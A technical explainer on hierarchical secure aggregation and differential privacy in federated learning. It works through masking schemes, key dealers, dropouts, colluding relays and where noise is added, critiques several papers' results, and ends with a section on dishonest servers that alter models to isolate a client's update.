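|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 19 | 50 |
| 100 | 150 | 119 | 150 |
| 500 | 550 | 519 | 550 |
| 949 | 999 | 968 | 999 |
| 950 or more | – | – | impossible |

The saving shrinks as the number of colluders grows and disappears at the highest number the scheme can tolerate. The shape of the hierarchy matters less. Fifty relays with 20 clients each would need 149 symbols for 100 colluders, because the server's requirement would then be the larger one.

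For larger systems, Zhang and colleagues build the keys from a polynomial. With three relays, two clients per relay and two colluders, the theorem requires four random symbols, which become the coefficients of a cubic polynomial. The first five keys are the polynomial's values at five different points, and the sixth is minus the sum of the other five, so all six add up to zero. If the dealer chooses the points well, any four of the six keys are independent. In the running example, the polynomial would have 150 coefficients, and any 150 of the 1,000 keys would be independent.

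Each client still needs its own key, as long as its update, so using less randomness does not reduce the amount of data the dealer sends, although the paper presents it as a saving in key distribution. For a model with a million 16-bit parameters, a sum over 1,000 clients needs 26 bits per number. Each key is then 3.25 megabytes per round, and the dealer sends out 3.25 gigabytes in total whether it started from 150 random symbols or 999. The dealer does generate fewer random numbers, but this usually takes fewer resources than distributing the keys.

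The masks add only those extra bits per number to the traffic. The server receives 20 model-sized messages instead of 1,000, as it does when intermediaries forward plain group sums. It can see only the sum over all 1,000 clients, as under flat secure aggregation, so Elkordy and colleagues' smaller leakage bound for that sum applies.

Without a readable group sum, a relay cannot average its group several times before reporting, so every local averaging step has to go through the server. The server also can no longer inspect the groups one by one for signs of tampering.

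### When clients or relays drop out

The one-round scheme needs every key. If client 6 goes offline, relay 2 sends 26 + 88 = 114, or 13 modulo 101, and the server gets 43 + 13 = 56 instead of 25, the sum of the five remaining values. The excess of 31 comes from client 6's missing key, and the server cannot remove it. With 1,000 phones and a dropout rate of 10%, practically every round would fail this way.

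*On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation* adds a second round to handle dropouts. It assumes that at least $U_0$ relays stay online, each with at least $V_0$ clients.

1. Before training, the dealer gives each client a random mask as long as its update. These masks do not cancel. The dealer also gives each client one short coded piece of every client's mask.
2. In the first round, each client sends its update plus its mask. Each relay adds up what arrives and sends the sum to the server.
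3. The relays report which clients answered. The server makes one list from the reports of the relays still online and sends it back through them.
4. In the second round, each client still online adds up its coded pieces for the clients on the list and sends the result, which is much shorter than an update. Each relay forwards $V_0$ of these results.
5. The server solves for the sum of the listed masks and subtracts it from the first-round total.

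The server learns the sum of the masks but no individual mask. The security definition allows for late messages from clients who seemed to have dropped out. These messages stay hidden because nobody reveals the masks that cover them. The second private mask in Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol also protects late messages.

In this notation, the condition that the surviving clients outnumber the colluders is $U_0V_0 > T$. Otherwise the colluders could compute all the second-round answers the server needs for any list it chose, and the server could unmask the sum of a smaller set of clients.

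The paper presents this condition as necessary and sufficient, but relay security seems to need a stricter one. If only $U_0$ relays with $V_0$ clients each remain, a relay that colludes with all the surviving clients of the other relays can again reproduce everything the server sees. So $T$ must also be below $(U_0-1)V_0$. One of the paper's examples, with $U_0 = V_0 = T = 2$, violates this bound. If two relays remain with two clients each and both clients of relay 2 collude with relay 1, relay 1 can compute the sum of its own two clients' updates. In the earlier case of 17 surviving relays with 45 clients each, the stricter bound lowers the largest tolerable number of colluders from 764 to 719.

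The first round costs one symbol per update symbol on every link. In the second round, each client sends $1/(U_0V_0 - T)$, and each relay needs to send somewhere between

$$\frac{1}{U_0 - \lfloor T/V_0 \rfloor} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{U_0 - T/V_0}$$

symbols per update symbol. With $U_0 = 2$, $V_0 = 3$ and $T = 1$, that is 1/5 for clients and between 1/2 and 3/5 for relays. (The theorem as printed gives clients a rate of 3/5, but the scheme and the proof both give 1/5.)

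The clients split their updates into blocks of five symbols, so each mask also has five symbols per block. The dealer adds one extra random symbol, which makes six unknowns, and gives each client one combination of the six. Because of the extra symbol, a single colluder's pieces reveal nothing about the masks. In the second round, a client sends one symbol for each block of five, which gives the 1/5. Two relays forward three answers each, or 3/5 of a symbol per update symbol, and the server solves six equations for the six unknowns. Nobody has shown whether a better code could reduce this 3/5 to 1/2.

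In a large system, the repair requires little communication. If at least 17 of the 20 relays stay online with at least 40 clients each, and 100 clients collude, each client's second message is 1/580 the size of its update, and each relay's is about 1/15. Storage is the larger burden. In every round, each client holds a full-size mask and 1,000 coded pieces, one for every client, which bring its key material to 2.7 times the size of the update.

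*Hierarchical Secure Distributed Linearly Separable Computation with Arbitrary Heterogeneous Data Assignment* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) handles dropouts differently, by having several clients in a group hold copies of the same data. The scheme allows groups of different sizes and limits collusion separately in each group. Its communication is the minimum possible in one range of settings and within a factor of two of the minimum elsewhere. But it assumes that relays never fail, and every dataset in a group must have more copies there than the number of clients that may drop out. The scheme could suit an organisation that spreads its own data over many machines, but it does not suit phones or hospitals whose data exist in one place.

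### Relays that pool what they see

The 150 random symbols are enough only if the relays don't share the messages they receive. If the two relays in the six-client example do share them, they can add the numbers from clients 1 and 4 to get 71, and those from clients 2 and 5 to get 70 modulo 101. Each pair's keys add up to $N_4$, so subtracting one sum from the other removes the masks and leaves the difference between the pairs' updates, (5 + 6) − (8 + 2) = 1.

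In the running example, three relays could pool their 150 messages safely if no client colluded, because any 150 keys are independent. Four relays would have 200 messages masked by only 150 independent keys, so they could learn 50 combinations of the updates. A dealer that used all 999 symbols would prevent this, and even 20 relays working together would then see no more than the server of a flat system does. The hierarchy saves randomness by giving up this protection, which would matter if one company ran several relays.

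Xu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *On hierarchical secure aggregation against relay and user collusion*, give a scheme in which coalitions of relays and clients up to certain sizes learn nothing. Each client connects to $n$ relays and splits its message among them, so each link carries $1/n$ of a symbol per update symbol, which they prove is the minimum. If each of the 1,000 clients connected to two of the 20 relays, each relay would serve 100 clients, and each link would carry a message half the size of an update.

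The general construction needs large random keys. Xu and colleagues found the smallest possible key size only for some networks in which clients connect to neighbouring relays around a ring. They also assume a trusted server that does not collude, and their security definition does not limit what the server learns. The scheme therefore protects clients from relays but does not guarantee the second condition.

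A ring of relays saves even more if the relays do not collude. *Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Cyclic User Association* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a ring with as many clients as relays, where each client connects to $B$ consecutive relays. As long as $B$ is smaller than the number of relays, each relay sends the server only $1/B$ symbols per update symbol, and each client's key is only $1/B$ as long as its update. With 20 clients, 20 relays and $B = 4$, the keys together need 4 random symbols per update symbol instead of 19.

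The key can be shorter because each client reuses it on all of its links. Suppose a client splits its update into two halves, 5 and 8, and masks both with 40. One relay receives 45 and the other receives 48, and neither learns anything from its value alone. If the relays compare values, they learn that the halves differ by 3. The scheme therefore assumes that relays never share what they receive, and it does not account for colluding clients.

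Egger and colleagues allow for collusion among base stations and use no dealer. Each client makes its own random mask, adds it to its update and splits the result into secret shares for several base stations. It sends the mask to only one station. The stations then pass along a running sum of the masks, and the last station sends the total to the server, which subtracts it.

A client that can reach more stations sends smaller shares. When one station may be dishonest, a client that reaches three stations sends each of them a share half the size of its update, while a client that reaches two sends each a share as large as the update. Including the mask, the first client uploads 2.5 times the size of its update and the second uploads 3 times. Passing the masks along the chain also takes time, because each station waits for the one before it.

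This version fails if a station colludes with the server, because the server holds some clients' masked updates and the station holds their masks. In the stronger version, clients also split their masks into shares, and the scheme chooses stations so that the sums of masked updates and the sums of masks never cover the same set of clients, except for the full set. Egger and colleagues consider a case with six clients and five stations, where the server, two stations and one client may all collude. The stronger version's messages total 48 times the size of one update. The weaker version's total about 23 times, and any scheme with the weaker guarantee needs at least about 16.

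*Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Heterogeneous Security Constraints and Arbitrary User Collusion* (2025) lets the designer specify which clients' updates need protection and which groups of clients might collude, and allows relays to have different numbers of clients. A consortium could, for example, consider only collusion between hospitals with the same owner. The links carry as much data as before, but the total amount of key now depends on how the protected clients and the possible coalitions overlap.

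### The dealer and the keys

Most of these schemes rely on a trusted key dealer. The dealer takes no part in training and sees no messages, so it could be an organisation with no other role in the system, but it knows every key. If it shared client 1's key with relay 1, the relay could subtract 40 from 45 and recover the value 5. Clients who distrust their intermediary must therefore trust the dealer instead. Egger and colleagues' scheme needs no trusted dealer, but it creates more traffic and requires several stations within reach of every client.

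The dealer also has to send the keys to the clients over a channel that nobody else can read. If it uses an ordinary encrypted connection, an attacker with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and get the keys. To remain secure against such an attacker, the scheme would have to deliver the keys physically, for example by loading them onto a hospital's server in advance.

Each client must also use a new key in every round. Suppose client 1 uses the key 40 for the value 5 and again for the value 6. Its relay receives 45 and then 46, which reveals that the value rose by 1. Reusing the key over many rounds would reveal the client's whole sequence of updates except for its starting point. For 200 rounds with a million-parameter model, the dealer would have to deliver 650 megabytes of keys to each client, before any allowance for dropouts.

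*On the Capacity of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Groupwise Keys* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) studies keys that could make the dealer unnecessary. Every set of $G$ clients shares its own independent key, and each client masks its update with a combination of all the keys it holds. $G = 1$ is impossible because no two clients would share a key, so the masks could never cancel. For larger $G$, the clients and relays still send one symbol per update symbol. Let $a$ be the number of shared keys held by at least one client of a given relay, and $b$ the number of keys whose holders belong to two or more relays. Each key then needs at least $V/a$ or $(U-1)/b$ symbols, whichever is larger. Relay security requires the first bound, because a key held only by other relays' clients cannot hide this relay's messages. Server security requires the second, because a key shared only within one relay's group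 cancels before the server receives anything.

With two relays, two clients each and keys shared by pairs, there are six keys, $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 4. The fractions are 2/5 and 1/4, so 2/5 of a symbol is enough for each key. In the running example, 499,500 pairs of clients would each share a key about 1/975 the size of an update. Each client has 999 partners, so it would hold about 1.03 symbols of key per update symbol, close to the minimum of one. This design does not protect against colluding clients, and Lu and colleagues assume a trusted party that hands out the keys. But Zhang and colleagues point out in the paper on rings of relays that pairs of clients could agree on their keys themselves. If they used a Diffie–Hellman exchange, the keys would be only as safe as that exchange.

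None of these guarantees covers a party that alters messages. If relay 1 sent 44 instead of 43, the server would compute 33 instead of 32 and could not detect the error.

### Short secrets instead of long keys

Claude Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. Practical protocols give up perfect secrecy and expand short secrets into pseudorandom masks, which hide updates only from attackers who cannot break the underlying cryptography.

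The dealer's keys do not shrink in this way. Client 4's key is $N_4 - N_1$. To generate it from short secrets, client 4 would need the secret that generates $N_1$, which would reveal client 1's entire mask. Pairwise masks don't have this problem because both clients in a pair are allowed to know the mask they share.

The pairwise masks in Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol can therefore serve as a relay scheme. If clients share masks with partners in all 20 groups, each relay sees only masked updates, and its sum stays masked until the server adds the sums from all the relays. Both conditions then hold against attackers with limited computing power, without a dealer. Clients derive new masks for each round from the same short secrets. Each client has to set up secrets with clients in other groups, but a sparse pattern like that of SecAgg+ keeps the number of partners small.

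Deriving masks from a Diffie–Hellman exchange is the more practical choice for most deployments. The argument for long keys is strongest when data stay sensitive for decades, because an attacker who stores masked updates today could unmask them later if a quantum computer broke the exchange. Clients can switch to a quantum-resistant exchange, but its security also rests on an assumption about what is hard to compute.

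*RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025) uses intermediate servers to relieve clients of setting up secrets, and its clients never interact with one another. The intermediate servers collect masked models and help the central server remove the masks of clients that drop out. By the paper's count, Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol needs a new setup and four exchanges of messages in every training round, and tolerates losing up to a third of the clients. RLSA-PFL needs one setup for all of training and two exchanges per round, and it still works if all but two clients drop out. Clients can join at any round, whereas Flamingo, which also has a single setup, requires the participants to be known before training starts.

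The intermediate servers in RLSA-PFL are not relays as Zhang and colleagues use the term. Traffic at the central server still grows with the number of clients times the size of the model, so it doesn't fall 50-fold as it does when each relay sends a single sum. The design also depends on who runs the intermediate servers. Sultan and colleagues suggest cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure because they consider them more reliable and better trusted than other users.

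## Noise added by the intermediary

Relays and masks can hide everything from the central server except the exact total over all clients, but that total can still expose an unusual client. Differential privacy limits this exposure by adding random noise, so that the result has nearly the same distribution whether or not a given client took part. In 2022 Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed having intermediaries add the noise, an arrangement they called hierarchical differential privacy. Clients then have to trust their intermediary, but not the central server.

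For a group of 50, one round goes as follows.

1. The intermediary selects clients, and each one trains on its own data.
2. Each client clips its update to a length of at most $C$ and sends it to the intermediary.
3. The intermediary adds up the clipped updates and divides by 50, the number of participants it expected.
4. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma C/50$ to every coordinate and forwards the result.
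5. The central server averages the 20 noisy group averages and updates the model.

The noise multiplier $\sigma$ depends on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the number of rounds. The intermediary scales the noise to $C/50$ because one client can change the group average by at most that much. It can add the noise before or after averaging with the same result if the noise is scaled to match, because noise of $\sigma C$ on the sum becomes $\sigma C/50$ when the intermediary divides by 50. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recommend averaging first, since one client changes an average less than a sum. Even if the group uses secure aggregation, as they also recommend, the intermediary still sees the exact group sum.

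### How much noise ends up in the model

Suppose all 1,000 clients take part with equal weight. Adding or removing one client changes that client's update, its group's sum or the overall total by at most $C$. Each design therefore needs the same noise, $\sigma C$, on whichever of these it protects, but the designs differ in how many separate draws of noise they make.

The variances of independent draws add up, so $k$ draws of $\sigma C$ have a combined standard deviation of $\sqrt{k}\,\sigma C$. Dividing by the 1,000 clients gives the noise in the final average:

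$$\frac{\sqrt{k}\,\sigma C}{1000} .$$

| Who adds the noise | Draws $k$ | Noise in the final average | Relative to central noise | Who handles exact numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central server | 1 | $0.001\,\sigma C$ | 1 | The central server |
| 20 intermediaries | 20 | $0.0045\,\sigma C$ | $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ | Each intermediary, for its group |
| 1,000 clients | 1,000 | $0.032\,\sigma C$ | $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ | Each client, for its own update |

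The baseline in the first row protects only against people who see the finished model, because the server has the exact total before it adds noise. Protecting against the server as well multiplies the noise by 4.5, and also protecting against the intermediary multiplies it by a further $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1.

These factors matter because the noise is already large. For a single release with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\sigma$ is about 9.7. With $C = 1$, 1,000 clients, 20 intermediaries and a small model of 10,000 parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 0.97 if the server adds it, 4.3 if the intermediaries do and 31 if the clients do. The average update has a length of at most 1. Training can tolerate some of this noise because noise from different rounds partly cancels, but the more usual remedy is more clients. To match central noise with 1,000 clients, a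 system with 20 intermediaries would need about 4,500 clients, and one in which clients add their own noise would need a million. Chandrasekaran and colleagues adapted their algorithm from a 2018 study by McMahan and others, which an overview of private federated learning by Wei and colleagues lists with populations of up to 763,430 clients.

For $s$ groups of $m$ clients, the noise in the final average is $\sigma C/(m\sqrt{s})$. Doubling the size of every group halves the noise, while doubling the number of groups reduces it by only 29%. With the 1,000 clients split into 10 groups of 100, the noise would be 3.2 times the central baseline, and with 100 groups of 10 it would be 10 times the baseline. Larger groups therefore improve accuracy and also hide each member better.

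### Two observers, two guarantees

Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that if $k$ clients each add enough noise for a guarantee of $\varepsilon$, the average of their updates has a guarantee of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$. This is because the average contains the noise of all $k$ clients, while any one client's data affect it no more than before. If $s$ intermediaries add the noise, the same reasoning gives $\varepsilon/\sqrt{s}$. With 20 intermediaries and $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee is 0.22.

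They describe $\varepsilon/\sqrt{s}$ as the privacy budget from the central server's perspective, but this figure applies only to someone who sees only the final average, such as another client or a user of the model. The server receives all 20 noisy group averages and can examine each one. The average from a client's group contains one draw of noise, so the guarantee against the server is $\varepsilon = 1$. The other 19 averages don't weaken this guarantee, because they don't include the client's data.

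The same limit applies when the clients add the noise. The stronger $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$ guarantee holds against the server only if secure aggregation hides the individual noisy updates.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also suggest that secure aggregation acts like shuffling, which breaks the link between messages and senders, and that this would improve the guarantee from $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$ to $\varepsilon/k$. This counts the same noise twice. The sum of $k$ noisy updates has noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{k}\,\sigma C$ whether or not they are shuffled first, and that noise alone determines the guarantee for the sum. Their reported values don't include this extra factor.

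### The 2022 experiments

Chandrasekaran and colleagues simulated training on handwritten digits from EMNIST, divided among 3,383 clients, and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each divided among 500 clients. In each of 200 rounds, they sampled 100 clients, which trained for five passes over their data. The hierarchical version used 10 intermediaries. The EMNIST model had one hidden layer, and the CIFAR models had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They ran each configuration once, so the results have no error bars.

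They compared noise added by the central server, the intermediaries and the clients, and reported these values of $\varepsilon$ at the end of training. The computed rows are the central value divided by $\sqrt{10}$ for the intermediaries and by $\sqrt{100}$ for the clients.

| Dataset | Central noise | Intermediary noise | Client noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, reported | 3.06 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
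| EMNIST, computed | 3.06 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, reported | 24.80 | 7.48 | 2.48 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, computed | 24.80 | 7.84 | 2.48 |

The reported values therefore come from the formula and are not separate measurements of privacy. The EMNIST values look cut off instead of rounded, and 7.48 is probably 7.84 with two digits swapped. Chandrasekaran and colleagues confirm the use of the formula in their 2024 conference version. They set all three schemes to the same budget, 3.06 for EMNIST and 24.80 for CIFAR-10, and then converted each to the guarantee for the final average. They state the conversion formula for $\varepsilon$ below 1, so it is only a rough guide at 24.80.

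Without noise, the models reached about 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 28% on CIFAR-100. Central noise lowered both figures. Accuracy with intermediary noise was close to that with central noise on all three datasets, and much higher than with client noise on CIFAR-100. On EMNIST, an easy task, all three schemes did well. With 100 clients and 10 intermediaries, intermediary noise is 3.2 times as large as central noise in the final average, and client noise is 10 times as large. The accuracy results suggest that these models could tolerate about three times the central noise, but not ten times on the harder tasks.

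Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that hierarchical noise cuts the privacy loss by nearly 67% at almost the same accuracy as central noise. Most of this reduction comes from having $\sqrt{10}$ times as much noise in total, since $1 - 1/\sqrt{10}$ is 68%. A central server could get the same guarantee for the final model by adding that much noise itself, and the model would be exactly as noisy. Moving the noise to the intermediaries therefore gives no extra protection against people who see only the model. It does keep exact numbers from the central server, but the table doesn't measure that benefit.

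The privacy budgets also limit what can be concluded from the accuracy results. In the CIFAR experiments, the protection against the server has an $\varepsilon$ of 24.80, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 59 billion and is hardly a guarantee. The EMNIST budget of 3.06 allows a factor of 21.

In further tests with 10 to 50 intermediaries, accuracy fell as the number of intermediaries rose, as the derivation predicts. Increasing the number of clients per round from 100 to 300 barely improved accuracy, although it should cut the noise to a third when the other settings stay the same. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had expected a stronger effect and suspect that the even distribution of the CIFAR data may explain why they did not see one.

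### The reconstruction test

They also tested whether the noise stops a curious client from reconstructing images. They used four clients in two groups, each with one image per batch. The attacking client subtracted its own contribution from the global update and ran a gradient inversion attack on the remainder. They scored the results with LPIPS, which compares two images through the internal activations of a trained neural network.

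| Who adds the noise | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.680 | 0.596 | 0.564 |
| Central server | 0.620 | 0.494 | 0.474 |
| Intermediaries | 0.599 | 0.452 | 0.460 |
| Clients | 0.571 | 0.423 | 0.447 |

Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat a larger LPIPS score as a better reconstruction, and conclude that client noise protects best, followed by intermediary noise and central noise. But LPIPS is normally a distance, which is 0 for identical images and rises as they become less alike. If the reported scores are distances, the attack worked best against the most noise and worst against no noise, which is hard to believe. They may have reported a similarity score, such as one minus the distance, or the attack may have failed in every case, leaving scores that mean little.

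The reported order is plausible, because with two groups and four clients the noise in the final average has the ratio $1 : \sqrt{2} : 2$ when the central server, the intermediaries or the clients add it, respectively. But the scores for the three schemes differ by only 0.03 to 0.07 on each dataset and come from single runs, and it is unclear whether higher or lower scores are better. The test is therefore weak evidence for any ranking. It also does not cover an attack by the central server, the party that hierarchical noise should protect against.

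### When clients trust only some intermediaries

Some groups may trust their intermediary while others don't. For example, a network operator might run some base stations itself and rent others. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed a scheme for this case, M²FDP, in *Differentially-Private Multi-Tier Federated Learning*. It allows any number of layers between the clients and the central server. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) published a longer analysis under the same title.

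An intermediary counts as trusted only if all the parties that report to it trust it. If any intermediary below it is untrusted, it is untrusted too. The central server is always untrusted. Noise then enters wherever data pass from trusted to untrusted hands:

- A client sends its model without noise to a trusted intermediary, and adds noise before sending it to an untrusted one.
- A trusted intermediary adds noise before it reports to an untrusted party.
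- An untrusted intermediary adds no noise, because everything it received already contains some.

Each client's data thus receive protective noise once on the way to the server. In the running example, a trusted group contributes one draw of noise and an untrusted group contributes 50. The noise in the final average depends heavily on the last few untrusted groups.

| Trusted intermediaries out of 20 | Draws of noise | Noise relative to central noise |
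|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 510 | 22.6 |
| 15 | 265 | 16.3 |
| 19 | 69 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.5 |

Trusting half the intermediaries removes less than a third of the noise, and a single untrusted intermediary nearly doubles it compared with full trust. The conference paper by Chandrasekaran and colleagues gives the corresponding privacy guarantee against people who see only the final average as $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\beta s m + (1-\beta)s}$, where $\beta$ is the fraction of groups that use client noise. The 2022 version instead added the privacy budgets of the two kinds of group, which overstates the total.

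Additional trusted layers reduce the noise if they leave fewer parties reporting to the server. If the 20 intermediaries report to four regional servers that everyone trusts, only the regional servers add noise. The final average then contains four noise draws, and its noise is twice the central baseline instead of 4.5 times.

In M²FDP, trusting an intermediary also means trusting the other members of its group. Groups average several times between reports to the server, and a trusted intermediary sends the group's model back to its clients without noise. A member can therefore subtract its own contribution from the exact group model. The privacy guarantee protects against the central server and untrusted intermediaries, but not against this attack.

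### What the convergence result says

Chen and colleagues bound the average squared gradient of the loss over $T$ rounds, which is close to zero when training has nearly settled. Part of the bound shrinks as $T$ grows, but the part caused by the noise does not. The noise part grows with the number of parameters and with the fourth power of the number of local steps between reports, and falls with the square of $\varepsilon$.

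In this part of the bound, noise from trusted intermediaries has a factor of $1/m^2$, where $m$ is the size of the smallest group, while noise from clients has a factor of $1/m$ at best. These factors match the variances derived above. An intermediary's noise with standard deviation $\sigma C/m$ has variance $\sigma^2C^2/m^2$, while the noise in the average of $m$ noisy updates has variance $\sigma^2C^2/m$, which is 50 times larger for a group of 50. The bound does not depend on the number of groups, although noise from different groups also averages out.

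The claim that the rest of the bound shrinks with $T$ seems to be wrong as stated. More rounds require more noise per round, and to compensate, Chen and colleagues make the learning rate at most proportional to $1/T$. The steps then become so small that the model hardly moves. For example, suppose the loss is $w^2/2$, $w$ starts at 1, each round has one local step, and the budget is so loose that the noise is negligible. Their rule allows a learning rate of at most $1/(T\sqrt{t+1})$ in round $t$. After 10,000 rounds, $w$ is still 0.98 and the average squared gradient is 0.97, but the bound is about 0.01. The effect of group size doesn't depend on this part of the argument, because it follows from how much one client can change an average.

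### What the experiments found

The experiments used 50 simulated devices in 10 groups, with a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 1$ for all of training. This guarantee covers one training example, whereas Chandrasekaran and colleagues clip each client's whole update, so the budgets in the two papers are not comparable. The devices held different mixtures of classes, and in the 2024 experiments each had images from only three of the ten.

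Chen and colleagues mainly compared M²FDP with HFL-DP, an earlier scheme in which every client adds noise. They treat HFL-DP as M²FDP with no trusted intermediaries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues consider the original HFL-DP's privacy analysis flawed because the scheme clips and adds noise only in some rounds. When clients trusted half the intermediaries, M²FDP was more accurate than HFL-DP by 5% on handwritten letters and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, by 13% on CIFAR-10 and by 16% on CIFAR-100.

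The longer paper reports that accuracy with full trust was within 4% of training without noise on all four datasets. The 2024 paper, which used a different model for Fashion-MNIST, reports gaps of 8% on CIFAR-10 and 3% on Fashion-MNIST. Full trust's advantage over HFL-DP grew with stricter privacy budgets, and at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it improved accuracy by 40% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on Fashion-MNIST.

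Experiments also supported the group-size result. Starting from two groups of five devices, Chen and colleagues expanded the network to 50 devices, either by adding groups of five or by enlarging the two groups to 25 each. Larger groups gave better accuracy. If all the intermediaries are trusted, the noise in the final average is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times smaller with two groups of 25 than with ten groups of five.

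Another experiment varied the number of layers between clients and server. With full trust, adding a second layer raised accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 7%, and adding a third raised it by another 10%. With no trusted intermediaries, accuracy stayed about the same. But each new layer also quadrupled the number of devices, from 8 to 32 to 128, while two intermediaries continued to report to the server. In the fully trusted system, each of those two therefore averaged updates from four times as many devices, which cut the noise fourfold each time. The experiment doesn't show that extra layers help when the number of clients stays the same.

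Chen and colleagues also tested an algorithm that adjusts the learning rate, the number of local steps and the share of participating devices. More local steps reduce communication but increase the noise term. The algorithm reached a target accuracy with 18% less energy on CIFAR-10 and 25% less on Fashion-MNIST than M²FDP with fixed settings.

### Groups of different sizes

When groups are unequal, unlike the twenty equal groups above, the noise depends on whether the server weights clients or groups equally. In the consortium organised by country that Rangwala and colleagues describe, the regions have 30, 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1 members. If each intermediary adds noise of $\sigma C$ to its sum and the server weights every client equally, the six draws give the final average noise of $\sqrt{6}\,\sigma C/50$, or $0.049\,\sigma C$. The algorithm of Chandrasekaran and colleagues weights every group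 equally instead. The two single-member regions then each contribute noise of $\sigma C$ with a weight of one sixth, and the noise in the final average rises to $0.245\,\sigma C$, five times as much.

Unequal regions cause a similar problem when the clients add the noise and want protection only from observers above the intermediaries. A client alone in its region needs the full $\sigma C$, but a client in a region of 30 needs only $\sigma C/\sqrt{30}$ because the other members' noise helps to hide its update. If the whole consortium uses one noise level, every client must add the full $\sigma C$, and the total contains 50 full draws. If each region uses the level it needs, the noise in each region adds up to one full draw, so the total contains six and the variance falls by 88%.

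Rangwala and colleagues turn this idea into a method, Fulcrum, which also handles clients of different weights. For a fixed total amount of noise, it minimises the leakage bound for the least protected client. The possible saving depends only on the region sizes and weights, so operators can calculate it before training. Rangwala and colleagues calculate 88% for consortia organised by country and 83% to 88% for mobile networks. At $\varepsilon = 0.99$, accuracy improved by up to 14.84 percentage points on images and 12.16 on text when regions were very unequal, but did not improve when they were equal.

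Fulcrum weakens protection against the intermediary. Each client in the 30-client region adds only 18% as much noise as a lone client, and the intermediary sees that client's update directly unless the group uses secure aggregation.

### Clients can share the work of adding noise

Secure aggregation lets clients supply the noise without the factor of 32. *DP-Hype* (2025), a method for privately choosing training settings across institutions, notes that if $n$ clients each add noise with variance $\sigma^2/n$ and a secure protocol reveals only the sum, the noise in the sum has variance $\sigma^2$. The method relies on this fact. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data, calls the approach distributed differential privacy. One client's noise is usually too small to protect that client's update on its own, so the guarantee depends on the server seeing only the sum.

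In a group of 50 that uses secure aggregation, each client would add noise of $\sigma C/\sqrt{50}$, or $0.14\,\sigma C$. The group sum would contain noise of $\sigma C$, the same as in hierarchical differential privacy, and the intermediary would never see an exact sum. If the masks cancel only at the central server, the noise can be split among all 1,000 clients. Each adds $0.032\,\sigma C$, for a total of $\sigma C$, and the noise in the model is the same as with a trusted central server. The factor of $\sqrt{20}$ disappears because the server no longer sees the 20 group averages separately.

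The group sum is equally noisy whether the clients or the intermediary add the noise, because 50 independent draws of $\sigma C/\sqrt{50}$ combine into one draw of $\sigma C$. Rangwala and colleagues describe a factor of $\sqrt{m}$ as the disadvantage of not relying on the intermediary for noise, because the noise required per client scales as $1/\sqrt{m}$ when clients add it and as $1/m$ when the intermediary does. That factor makes the sum noisier only if the clients want the full guarantee against the intermediary and don't use secure aggregation.

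Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024) consider letting clients recalibrate their noise in this way but still prefer intermediaries, partly because they expect better accuracy. By the same arithmetic, accuracy should be equal if the noise is calibrated for the same observer. Their other reasons are that many networks already have suitable intermediaries, such as home routers, and that secure aggregation has less overhead in small groups, which is equally true when the clients add the noise.

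In the scheme by Wei and colleagues, clients add Laplace noise and send shares of their gradients to several intermediate servers instead of using pairwise masks. Accuracy was substantially higher than with client noise alone. Splitting a gradient into shares doesn't change the sum, so the improvement has to come from adding less noise per client. This weaker noise is enough to protect clients only if at least one intermediate server doesn't disclose its shares.

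Masks and shares work on whole numbers, so the clients need whole-number noise. The overview by Wei and colleagues lists schemes that combine secure aggregation with such noise, drawn for example from a discrete version of the normal distribution or from the Skellam distribution, the distribution of the difference between two random counts.

The protection from shared noise also depends on how many clients stay and keep their noise secret. If 100 of the 1,000 clients drop out and another 100 tell the server what noise they added, the other 800 supply only 89% of the intended standard deviation, so each client has to add 12% more noise from the start to keep the guarantee. An honest intermediary's noise stays the same however many clients drop out or collude. But if the intermediary shares the exact group sum with the central server, its noise gives no protection. Clients who add their own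 noise under secure aggregation stay protected even if the intermediary colludes with the server, because it never has the exact sum.

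## Servers, intermediaries and clients that break the protocol

Masks and shared noise limit what a party can learn when everyone follows the protocol, but a dishonest party can change the messages it sends. The central server can send out models that make one client's update stand out in the sum. An intermediary can fill a group with clients it controls, or make up the group's sum. Clients can send updates meant to damage the model, and most defences against this require access to the individual updates that the intermediaries hide.

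### Altered models

Secure aggregation hides an update among other updates, but the server chooses the model that each client trains, and that model largely determines the update. Pasquini and colleagues used this to get around secure aggregation in 2021. If part of a network stays inactive for every input, that part's gradient is exactly zero. A dishonest server can give most clients a model with an inactive part and give its target a model in which that part works.

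In the three-client masking example, the clients held the values 5, 8 and 4. If clients 1 and 2 had trained the inactive version, their values would both have been 0. The masks would still have cancelled and the server would still have learned only the sum, but that sum would have been 4, which is client 3's value. Adding clients doesn't help if they also train the inactive version, because their values are 0 too. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes the attack as working with any number of clients, with only slight changes on the server's side.

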